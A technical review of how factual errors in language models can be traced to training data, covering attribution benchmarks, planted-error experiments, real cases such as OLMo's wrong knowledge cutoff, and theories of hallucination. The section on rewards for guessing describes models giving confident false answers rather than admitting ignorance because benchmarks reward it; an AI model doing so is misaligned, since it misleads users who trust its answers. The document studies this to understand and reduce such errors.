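The researchers therefore tested the repair by retraining, using FTRACE's Wikipedia examples and mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Because 11,522 examples were annotated as stating those facts, they removed each method's top 11,522 examples, divided roughly evenly among the facts. For each method, they fine-tuned new models on the remaining examples, usually eight with different seeds, and compared them with models trained on all the examples, which got 86% of the 50 facts right.

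| Examples removed | Share of the annotated sources among them | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and ten best tokens | 28% | 46 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All annotated sources | 100% | 9 |

The repair improved TRAK a great deal on this dataset, although TRAK's recall on CATT had not improved. This confirms that the two tests measure different things. Nearly all the gain came from the log-odds, and the ten-token rule made little difference.

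Removing every example that stated the facts lowered the score by only 9 points, while removing the examples EK-FAC chose lowered it by 46, even though nearly three quarters of them were not annotated sources. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern on FTRACE with TRAK and BM25. For the most part, the retrained model did not depend on the annotated sources to get these facts right.

Several things could explain this. The annotation is partly automatic and may miss sentences that state a fact. The model may also have learned facts indirectly, as in the Honolulu example. And because mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, fine-tuning may often have taught it how to answer this kind of question rather than the fact itself. In that case, the important examples would be any that teach the form of the answer.

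The side effects fit the last explanation. The log-odds removals also reduced accuracy on other facts of the same type by about 8 to 15 points, but changed accuracy on facts of other types by at most 4 points. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* concludes that some of the top-ranked examples teach a general pattern of answers. A developer who removed such examples to correct Halden's birthplace might make the model worse at other people's birthplaces. The list of examples to remove would also be long, since the largest removal in the experiment removed about 230 per fact.

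CATT avoids some of these problems because a model could have learned the invented values only from CATT's own documents. Its labels are therefore more reliable, but its setting is less like ordinary training, where a fact appears in many forms and a model can often guess it from other facts.

### Sentences that name one half of a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues studied the same question in the opposite order, first removing the supporting sentences and then checking which sentences the influence estimates would have chosen. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on the Wikipedia model. They also trained a pair of models on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. On the 601 facts with enough support there, accuracy fell by 3.7 points, from 18.8%. As with Wikipedia, the net drop combined larger losses and gains. The second model lost 52 of the 113 facts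 that the first had learned, and gained 30 others.

The removal covered co-occurrences, which are sentences that name both halves of a fact. It also covered sentences that name only one half, unless that half appeared in 30,000 or more sentences. For a fact about Paris and France, sentences that mention only France would probably have stayed. The filtered model could still learn which countries and cities are common answers, which may be enough to get some facts right.

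Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at the facts that only the full model had learned, where the removed sentences are most likely to have mattered. They ranked about 5 million sentences by how much more each supported the correct answer than a wrong one, and counted the co-occurrences in the top ten. The highest precision at 10 was 35% for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best, and K-FAC, a slightly simpler relative of EK-FAC, was close behind.

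In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Some of the rest contained only a relation phrase, such as "the capital of". About 22% of all the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, for example "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which makes one name count for much more in a very short sentence.

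The fragments look like a fault in the method, but the other single-entity sentences may not be. A sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city, and such sentences are far more common than those that also mention France. Testing whether they matter as much as K-FAC estimates would require removing only those sentences and retraining the model. Sindlinger and colleagues removed both kinds together, so the low precision could mean that K-FAC missed the real causes, or that most of the real causes are not statements of the fact.

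### From true facts to false answers

All these benchmark scores measure how well a method traces the correct answer, even where the model gave a different one, as it did for some of Chang and colleagues' questions. FTRACE tests only facts that the model got right, and Akyürek and colleagues give this as a reason to expect their task to be easier than ordinary document search. In CATT, the answer is also a single token, and its source is certain to be in the data. Someone investigating the Halden error has at most one of these advantages, the single-token answer.

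The difference between supporting and influential text should also apply to false answers. Neither BM25 nor a gradient depends on whether a statement is true. If a page says that Halden was born in Vienna, BM25 will probably find it as easily as a page that says Graz, and its rank will be equally poor evidence that it influenced the model's answer. Distractors should also cause trouble, since a real training set has many pages that say some other chemist was born in Vienna.

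The factor 1 − p also applies to false statements, but how much it matters depends on how well the model has memorised them. CATT's models trained on their documents between 4 and 200 times, while Chang and colleagues' model trained on C4 only twice. When they used TRAK with that model to rank Wikipedia sentences, TRAK's weight for a sentence ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 and hardly affected the results. Individual words in a passage can be highly predictable even when the average is not, so the log-odds correction might also help in pre-training. But improvements of 35 to 72 points are unlikely for a false birthplace that the model read once.

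For true facts, Sindlinger and colleagues found that ranking sentences by their influence on the correct answer gave much the same list as ranking them by the contrast between the correct answer and a wrong one. They attribute this to the correct answer having its own supporting sentences, while a wrong answer is one of many candidates with no evidence specific to it. A confabulation may well be such a wrong answer, so the contrast between Vienna and Graz could be more useful for the Halden error than it was for true facts.

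The benchmark scores may not carry over to confabulations at all. Recall is the share of true sources that a method finds, so it is undefined when there are none. These tests don't reward a method for revealing that no document states the answer, or penalize it for returning ten confident-looking results in that case. A recall of 1.00 on CATT therefore doesn't show whether the top result for "Vienna" is a source or just the least irrelevant page.

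Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on wrong answers. Their 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the test questions wrong, and they used TrackStar to search C4 for passages that influenced those answers. For 28.5% of them, the search found a passage that stated the model's answer. But many of the answers turned out to be correct alternatives. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset's answer was "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, though both countries have one. The share of false answers with a supporting passage must therefore be smaller than 28.5%, unless the dataset's errors are very unevenly distributed.

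The other falsehoods may still have had sources. TrackStar found a supporting passage for only about half of the correct answers, so it could easily have missed passages that supported the wrong ones. BM25 would have been better for this check, but Chang and colleagues report only TrackStar's results for wrong answers.

Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model said English instead of French, and one of the top passages repeated that an entry was "only available in English". Chang and colleagues suggest that when the model is wrong, it is often guessing from partial information, such as how common an answer is or what nationality a name suggests. They also found partial matches for some correct answers. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political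 scientist called Alemayehu G. Mariam.

This explanation is plausible, and it would make a lucky guess and a confabulation look alike in a ranked list. But Chang and colleagues only sorted the passages for the wrong answers into types. They didn't remove any and retrain the model, so we don't know whether it would still have answered "English". Researchers can get firmer evidence by planting a false statement in the training data, so that the wrong answer has a known source, unlike these 1,592.

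## Errors and contradictions in the training data

Attribution is most likely to succeed when some training text states the falsehood. In planted-error tests, researchers train a model on text containing deliberate errors until it repeats them, then check how high an attribution method ranks the planted examples.

### Planting errors and looking for them

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, planted errors in XSum, a collection of about 204,000 news articles with short summaries. They picked four pairs of places, such as England and China. When an article and its summary both mentioned England, they replaced "England" with "China" in the summary half the time. Each swap affected 722 to 2,383 summaries, or 0.35% to 1.2% of the data. They then fine-tuned BART-base, a small language model, on the altered data, and it learned to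 make the same mistakes.

Because a model that loses support for one wrong answer may switch to another, Ladhak and colleagues looked for examples that favour the faulty summary over the corrected one. Their method, CEA, starts with five faulty summaries and a corrected version of each. It trains one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another copy on the faulty ones, then compares the two copies' losses on each training example *z*:

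score(z) = loss of the corrected copy on z − loss of the faulty copy on z.

An article about coffee prices is about equally hard for both copies, so it scores near zero. An article about the England team paired with a summary about China is harder for the corrected copy, so it scores high. A classifier then learns to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and its output determines the ranking.

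Ladhak and colleagues measured average precision, which is 100 if every planted example ranks above all the other examples. Averaged over the four swaps, CEA scored 93, BM25 13, TracIn 3 and a random ranking 0.8. Most of CEA's advantage came from contrasting wrong outputs with right ones. On the swap of London for Belfast, CEA fell from 96 to 18 without the contrast, and TracIn rose from 2 to 87 when the contrast and the classifier were added.

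This is good evidence that it helps to ask why a model said Vienna rather than Graz, instead of only why it said Vienna. But the test suits CEA well, because the faulty and corrected summaries differ only in the swapped name, as do the planted examples and their originals. The classifier also learns what swapped summaries look like, so it can find one even if it didn't affect the model.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, used the same four swaps to test three chat models with 7 billion parameters. The planted errors made up about 2% of the data. Wu and colleagues argue that scores from a fine-tuned model also reflect what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Their method, DDA, subtracts that earlier part:

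score(z) = average of s(z) over the epochs of fine-tuning − s(z) before fine-tuning.

Here *s* is gradient similarity, and an epoch is one pass through the data. Like CEA, DDA then takes the difference between the scores for faulty and correct outputs.

Both studies report the probability that a randomly chosen planted example ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random ranking would give 50%. The table shows this probability for the swap of England for China.

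| Method | BART-base (Ladhak and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 88% | 78% |
| TracIn | 73% | 61% |
| TRAK | not tested | 59% |
| CEA | 98% | 59% |
| DDA | not tested | 93% |

DDA did best on all three models and all four swaps. On Llama 2, its score fell to 68% without the subtraction and to 85% without the averaging. CEA's drop from 98% to 59% shows the risk of relying on a high score from one experiment. Wu and colleagues ran CEA themselves on much larger models pretrained on far more text, so either the models or the set-up could explain the drop. The results covered here don't include a similar independent test of DDA.

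*Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes a later test whose false statements were more like a wrong birthplace. The test mixed 900 ordinary instructions with 100 false answers. In one version, the false answers used Na, the symbol for sodium, instead of Ag, the symbol for silver. In another, they replaced Canada with Korea. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such data, repeated the error on 78% to 87% of related test questions, while models fine-tuned on clean data never did.

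The method under test, RepT, represents each example by the model's internal state at the end of the question and the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the answer. It ranks training examples by how closely these two vectors match those of the false output. Planted errors made up 88% to 98% of RepT's top 100 results, compared with at most 53% for any other method.

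The comparison did not include BM25. Each planted answer contained the same wrong word, which would be rare in ordinary instructions, so a plain search for that word might also have worked well. The difference between the clean and contaminated models proves that the 100 false answers together caused the errors, but showing that the highest-ranked ones mattered most would require removing them and training again.

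A false answer may also come from a training example about a different fact. When a model gave Na (sodium) instead of silver as the element with atomic number 47, RepT highlighted a training example about the metal in a Roman coin that did not mention atomic numbers. The model seems to have learned to replace silver with sodium across topics, so an investigator who searched only for false statements about atomic numbers would have missed this example.

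### How natural errors differ

Planted errors are far easier to find than most natural ones would be. They made up between 0.35% and 10% of the data in these three studies, while three Vienna pages among 3.2 billion documents would be about one in a billion. If a method wrongly ranked one in a thousand ordinary documents above the Vienna pages, about 200 documents would be ahead of them in XSum, but 3.2 million would be ahead in the larger collection.

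Researchers also plant errors during fine-tuning, so they have a copy of the model from just before it learned them. DDA requires that copy. To use DDA on a page from pre-training, a developer would need a checkpoint from before the model trained on that page, and would have to know roughly when that happened.

Ladhak and colleagues also tried CEA on natural errors. They fine-tuned a larger BART model on New York Times articles, and 18.1% of its summaries named a person who did not appear in the article. Starting from 20 such summaries and their corrections, they ranked the training examples with CEA, BM25 and TracIn, removed the examples each method ranked highest, and retrained the model. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by CEA lowered the rate to 5.2%, compared with 14.8% for BM25 and 17.9% for TracIn. Removing about 23,000 examples in which software detected the same fault lowered the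 rate to 7.1%.

In a similar test on restaurant descriptions, CEA reduced the error rate from 6.1% to 2.8% using only five examples of errors. Hand-written rules reduced it to 1.4% but required much more human analysis.

Retraining confirms these improvements. But the training examples taught the model a general tendency to add names rather than a particular false fact. CEA found a large group of examples that caused this tendency, which is useful for cleaning a dataset but would not explain why a summary contains a particular name. Ladhak and colleagues also warn that removing examples may not help if errors come from patterns the model has overgeneralised rather than from faulty data.

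### Two errors outside the laboratory

Ai2's 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* reports that Ai2 used OLMoTrace to trace the claim to data from post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* describes the source as fine-tuning examples.

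According to *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), Ai2 removed fine-tuning examples and preferred responses that mentioned a cutoff date for its next model, which has 32 billion parameters. These mentions had come from the process that generated synthetic examples. If another language model wrote them, August 2023 may have been that model's own cutoff, in which case OLMo was repeating a date that was correct for the other model but not for itself.

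The diagnosis is plausible because OLMo is unlikely to have learned the date from anywhere else. Web pages written before a model existed rarely give its cutoff, and a model can't reliably infer the date from what it has learned. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated real cutoffs by measuring how well models predict successive versions of the same resource. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) summarises the finding that the date a model gives often doesn't match what it has learned.

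Removing the examples was the right way to test the diagnosis, but the new model also differed in size and in other parts of its training, and Ai2's announcement doesn't include the new model's answer to the same question. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model again without the examples would better isolate their effect. It would also take far less computation than repeating pre-training, so errors from fine-tuning are among the easiest to check.

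The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is harder to trace. It is meaningless, but by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

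To find out when language models picked up the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error also appeared in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They then compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

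The phrase is so odd that a model probably wouldn't produce it consistently without having read it. In that respect the evidence is stronger than it could be for Vienna, which any model might guess. But GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models generally memorise more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of size. The test also used snippets of the digitised articles. A model that had memorised the faulty text would complete them with the phrase, but it might not use the phrase when a scientist asks about microscopy.

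Even if Common Crawl was the source, the model could have learned the phrase from the faulty scans, the Iranian papers or pages that quoted either. The AI Incident Database gives a more cautious conclusion, that contamination from Common Crawl was "possibly" responsible. Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out the phrase to correct the error would also remove articles like theirs, which explain that it is nonsense.

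### Three types of error

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, looked for the sources of false statements on a larger scale. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine kinds of task, then searched large text collections for material related to some of the errors. They distinguish three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or a fact that the model took out of context.
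- Type C: neither was in the training data.

They assigned the types differently depending on the task, and when the model worked from a supplied text, they also asked whether it had misread that text.

| Task | What the researchers checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Importing software packages | Whether a nonexistent package's name appears in a text collection | Found for 38% to 72% of names, depending on the model (type B) |
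| US senators' education | Whether the collection contains the correct university, and whether documents state the wrong one | The correct university was commonly present for Llama models (type A) |
| Meetings between people who lived at different times | Whether both names appear in one document | Seldom, so type B was rare |
| Summaries | Whether the model misread the supplied text or added an outside fact | 83% misread, 17% added |
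| Simplified texts | Whether the hallucinated term appears in a text collection | Found for 65% of 49 terms |

The package figures need particular care because the researchers had the actual training data only for OLMo, where they found 28 of 73 names. For the other models, they searched public collections that the models may or may not have used: C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The highest figure, 72%, is for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29 names). Those names were on the public web, but the model may not have trained on the pages containing them.

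Many of the matching documents were also correct in their own context. Some names belonged to a file in one project, others to a function in a package or a program in another language. A document about Halden could mislead a model in the same way if it mentioned that she opened a laboratory in Vienna.

Finding a false package name in the training data doesn't show that the model learned it there. Some of the names, such as "my_class" and "your_project_directory", consist of common words that a model could combine even if the whole name never appeared in its training data. Researchers could check how often similar names that no model had produced appear in the data. If 40% of those did, finding 40% of the false names there would be little evidence that the data led models to produce them.

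It is also hard to show that a false statement is absent from the training data. For the senators, the researchers sampled ten documents that mentioned both the senator and the wrong university, so they could have missed a false statement in the others. They also note that training data can imply a fact without stating it in the form they searched for. They did not test whether particular documents caused particular errors, leaving that to later work.

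Types A and B can apply to the same error. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of news articles that say Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya. If four pages give Graz as Halden's birthplace and three give Vienna, her case also fits both types. The types describe what the data contain, so they don't explain why the model didn't give the correct answer.

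### Which version wins

Such a contradiction is one form of knowledge conflict. Conflicts can also arise between what a model learned in training and the information in its prompt, or between sources within the prompt. Conflicts within training data are common, partly because a collection can include several versions of one resource with different information, as Cheng and colleagues note. For example, an old encyclopaedia entry might give Halden's birthplace as Vienna, while the revised entry gives it as Graz.

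How often a fact appears in the training data is the best-studied influence on whether a model learns it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six checkpoints of an OLMo model and found that the model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if it appeared more often in the training data. This correlation emerged early in training and grew stronger, but it doesn't show that frequency causes better recall, since common facts may also be simpler or easier to guess.

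*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) provides experimental evidence that frequency can affect which of two candidates a model prefers, at least in additional training on controlled text. The researchers continued training several models on short biographies, varying how often each person appeared with an institution while keeping the total number of sentences per person the same. They then gave the models descriptions that fitted two people. More frequent pairing shifted the models' preference in the expected direction in all nine combinations of model and random seed.

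It also matters whether the errors agree with each other. Suppose ten pages give the correct city, Graz, and ten others each give a different wrong city. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives Graz a probability of 50% and each wrong city 5%. Graz would score higher than any single wrong city, even though nothing in the model favors true answers. If all ten wrong pages give Vienna, the two cities are tied at 50%.

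Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured whether models do more than reproduce frequencies. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible false solutions).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, so it modestly favoured the correct solutions. Smaller models did not favour them on this data. When all the errors of one type followed the same false rule, the models scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so they did not favour the correct solutions over consistent errors. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% mainly to the false solutions being slightly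 shorter.

When the false solutions were consistent, the model usually preferred whichever solution was more common in the training data. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20. The pattern was similar for Wikipedia text in which Krestnikov had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". With equal amounts of original and altered text, models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph 46% to 49% of the time.

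In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the effect of errors in the training data depended on whether the model could learn which error to expect. The correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% when the errors were random, and about 44% when a single visible digit in the problem determined the error. However, in the model for which Krestnikov reports the direct comparison, the correct solution was still more probable than the particular false solution in the data.

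One of the consistent rules, which corrupted only the first multiplication, was an exception. It left the correct solution with a share of 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov has no established explanation for this. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger and are trained on far more varied text. But the basic result suggests that one wrong birthplace copied across several websites is more dangerous than several unrelated mistakes.

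The order of the training data also matters. For Ai2's *Studying how models learn*, researchers inserted new facts at early, middle and late stages of training Olmo models, leaving the rest of the data unchanged. The model's confidence in a fact jumped straight after training on it, faded as training continued on other text, and jumped again when the fact reappeared. Exact repetition made the model learn and forget faster, while paraphrases slowed the forgetting. A late page about Vienna might therefore outweigh an earlier one about Graz, and three paraphrases might have a more lasting effect than three exact copies.

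How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't always determine whether a model learns it. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia with every mention of a person, place or thing labelled, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The models were more likely to answer a question correctly if its subject and answer appeared together in many passages. Yet the largest model, with 1 billion parameters, learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

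They suspected that wording was part of the reason. Among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had somewhat more passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Facts with one to ten passages, the range where Halden's birthplace would fall, showed no such difference. The style of a source may matter too. Krestnikov cites an earlier study, *Formality Is Favored* (2024), as evidence that models trained on conflicting texts tend to follow the more formal and polished version. A model could therefore favor a false birthplace from a well-edited biographical dictionary over the true one from a local history forum.

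### Why the true version failed

When the training data contain both versions, an explanation must cover why the model learned Vienna and why it didn't answer Graz. Finding only the Vienna pages doesn't explain the error, because four pages give the correct answer, Graz, and only three give Vienna.

The Graz pages might have come too early in training, or mentioned her birthplace only in a long list of chemists. An accurate influence estimate for "Vienna" would give these pages clearly negative scores if they had pushed the model away from Vienna, and scores near zero if they had made no difference. But someone who reads only the ten highest-scoring pages would not see the Graz pages.

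Training a new model without the Vienna pages would distinguish between two explanations. If the new model answers Graz, the Graz pages were sufficient for learning the fact, and the Vienna pages had outweighed them. If it answers Linz, the Graz pages were insufficient even without the conflicting Vienna pages. The developer would then need more or clearer text about Graz, and even that might not work. Nadkarni and colleagues found that adding or removing relevant documents had a consistent overall effect on whether models learned facts, but adding them did not guarantee learning and removing them did not always prevent it.

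### Errors that come from the prompt

Now suppose the user had pasted in a newspaper article that wrongly gives Vienna, or a search tool had added one to the prompt without the user's knowledge. The model may have copied the answer from the article. A search of the training data for "Mira Halden" and "Vienna" would still return a ranked list, perhaps including a page with the same error. An investigator who didn't know about the article could easily blame that page.

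In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues manually checked 100 false statements in summaries from the better-performing models. In 83% of cases, the model had mishandled the text in its prompt, for example by attaching an action to the wrong person. Searching the training data for such a statement would be a poor way to explain it.

A model's training affects whether it accepts a false statement in its prompt. Gottesman and colleagues gave their 1-billion-parameter model false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked it to complete "The capital of France is". The model most often adopted the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. An obscure chemist's birthplace would be such a case, so a single false sentence in the prompt could well override four training pages about Graz.

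Prompts can also contain sources that contradict each other. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models conflicting answers from a reliable source, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, and an unreliable one, Reddit. No model consistently followed the reliable source. When the reliable source came first, Llama 3.3 70B was roughly 16 to 19 percentage points more accurate, and GPT-4o was roughly 15 to 22 points less accurate. The order had no clear effect on o3-mini. Moving the Britannica passage could therefore change GPT-4o's answer without any change to the training data.

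A simple way to check for a learned preference is to ask the question without the documents. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) did this while studying how a model responds to two conflicting documents. On 55 questions, the model's answer without documents matched neither of them, so a learned preference for one answer was unlikely to explain its response to the conflict. The internal difference between conflicting and agreeing documents was even larger on these questions.

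In the Halden case, an investigator could remove the newspaper article from the prompt and resample the answer several times. If Vienna disappears from the answers, the article was probably responsible. The article may still have contributed if Vienna remains, because the prompt and the training data can each be enough to produce the error. The investigator could also change "Vienna" to "Linz" in the article. If the answer changes to Linz, the model is following the article. Both tests require the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions and search results, which someone outside the company that runs the model may not be able to obtain.

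## False answers that no training document states

Suppose the prompt contains only the question, and no page in the training data gives a birthplace for Mira Halden. One page describes her as an Austrian chemist. The model still answers Vienna. This is type C in the *HALOGEN* classification, and it is the hardest case for attribution because no training document states the false answer.

### A guess from 400 biographies

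The data also include biographies of 400 other Austrian chemists. Of these, 240 were born in Vienna, 64 in Linz, 48 in Graz and 48 elsewhere. A model that has learned these proportions, and nothing more specific about Halden, gives Vienna a probability of 240/400, or 0.60.

If a developer removes one Vienna-born chemist from the training data and retrains the model, the probability falls to 239/399, a drop of about 0.001. An effect that small is impractical to measure. If an effect of 0.01 takes about 200 training runs with a page and 200 without it to measure, an effect of 0.001 takes about 20,000 of each.

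In this simple model, removing all 240 accurate biographies reduces the probability of Vienna to zero, but Linz then leads with 64/160, or 0.40, ahead of Graz with 0.30. The developer would have replaced one wrong city with another, and Linz doesn't overtake Vienna until 177 of the biographies are removed.

So no single document is responsible for the answer, but the answer still depends on the data. If those 240 chemists had been born in Graz, the model would have answered Graz, and the user would have had no reason to suspect that it was a guess. Vienna is a good guess, with a 60% chance of being right if Halden resembles the chemists in the data.

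### Why rare facts lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues proved that pre-training tends to produce errors like this even if every training document is true. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

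error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Specifically, it is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold.

Suppose the training text always names a date when it discusses a birthday, and the model has learned nothing about a particular person's birthday. The model can do no better than chance on the test, so its error rate there is ½. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. The formula then implies that a well-calibrated model will get nearly every such birthday wrong.

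To estimate how many facts are missing in this way, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many others do not appear at all. Let *s* be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

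error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If *s* is 20%, the questions are about birthdays and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand, and that facts about different people are unrelated. Birthdays come close to meeting these assumptions, but birthplaces do not because 60% of the chemists come from one city. If there are only ten plausible cities, the term 2/E also lowers the bound by 22 percentage points, which could reduce it to zero.

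The theorem is also of limited use for attribution because it relates the error rate over a whole class of questions to a count over a whole training set. The pages that state a fact once contribute to that count, but they do not cause the errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned language models and found that repeating as few as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, with statistically significant reductions in six of eight configurations. This is good evidence that how often true facts appear in training affects how often a model makes false statements.

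Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear many times on the web. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

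### Calibration and memory

The bound contains δ, so a developer could avoid it by giving up calibration, as Kalai and colleagues accept. They consider confabulation inevitable only for base models, which have had pre-training but no fine-tuning, because a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never confabulates.

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. It shows that any innovation leads to false statements with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot prevent this. The proof uses an earlier version of the theory, without questions or the option of declining to answer, and assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The theorem therefore doesn't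 cover a model that infers new facts from what it has read, such as using the locations of Vienna and Graz to work out which is further north.

Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that these errors can occur even when the model has seen every true fact. They assume that the model has limited memory and must judge whether a plausible statement is true. If it accepts every true statement and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the false ones, it needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact when true statements are rare among plausible ones. That comes to 10 bits for wrongly accepting one false statement in 1,024 and 20 bits for one in about a million.

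Under the usual training loss, a model with limited memory provably does best by recalling all the true statements and giving some false ones equally high confidence. Forgetting facts, or being slightly unsure of everything, would give a higher loss. Experiments with small models trained on random strings, and with language models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs, showed the same tendency.

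On this account, the model might be confident of Vienna even if the data included a page that gives Graz, because the model is also storing millions of other facts. A list of pages about Vienna would not show this. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) combines both sources of error in one bound. It treats limited memory as a separate mechanism from missing facts and does not present it as a complete theory. The two explanations also call for different remedies, since adding Halden's obituary fills a gap in the data, but a model short of memory may fail to retain it.

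### Rewards for guessing

A fine-tuned assistant could still say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it guesses because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Answering Vienna earns 0.60 points on average, and declining to answer earns zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining.

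A large enough penalty for wrong answers makes declining the better choice. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering "Vienna" still has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it loses three points, the expected score is 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60, and the model should decline. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

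The 2026 paper tests the incentive with four models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, then declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when errors carried a one-point penalty. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected the more cautious version of each model.

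This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers' use of those scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules. OpenAI's summary of the work states that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. If the theory is right, the model gave a false birthplace for Halden partly because of a scoring rule, which doesn't appear in any training document.

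### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

Even if the data do contain one page that gives Graz as Halden's birthplace, the model may still answer Vienna, although every page is true and no other page is about her. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce this error. When two sets of statements share most of their wording, the model completes the shared part as the larger set does and ignores the words that distinguish the smaller set. In the paper's example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. In Halden's case, the shared part would be "the Austrian chemist … was born in", and the model would ignore her name.

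They measure the effect as

R = P(frequent answer | rare prompt) / P(frequent answer | frequent prompt).

If a model answers Vienna for 90% of the Vienna-born chemists and for 45% of the chemists with a single page that gives Graz, R is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues kept falsehoods out of the training data by training models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with between 2 and 100 frequent statements for each rare one. R rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of frequent statements per rare one, so doubling that number from 2 to 4 raised R as much as doubling it from 50 to 100. R also rose with the length of the shared wording and with model size.

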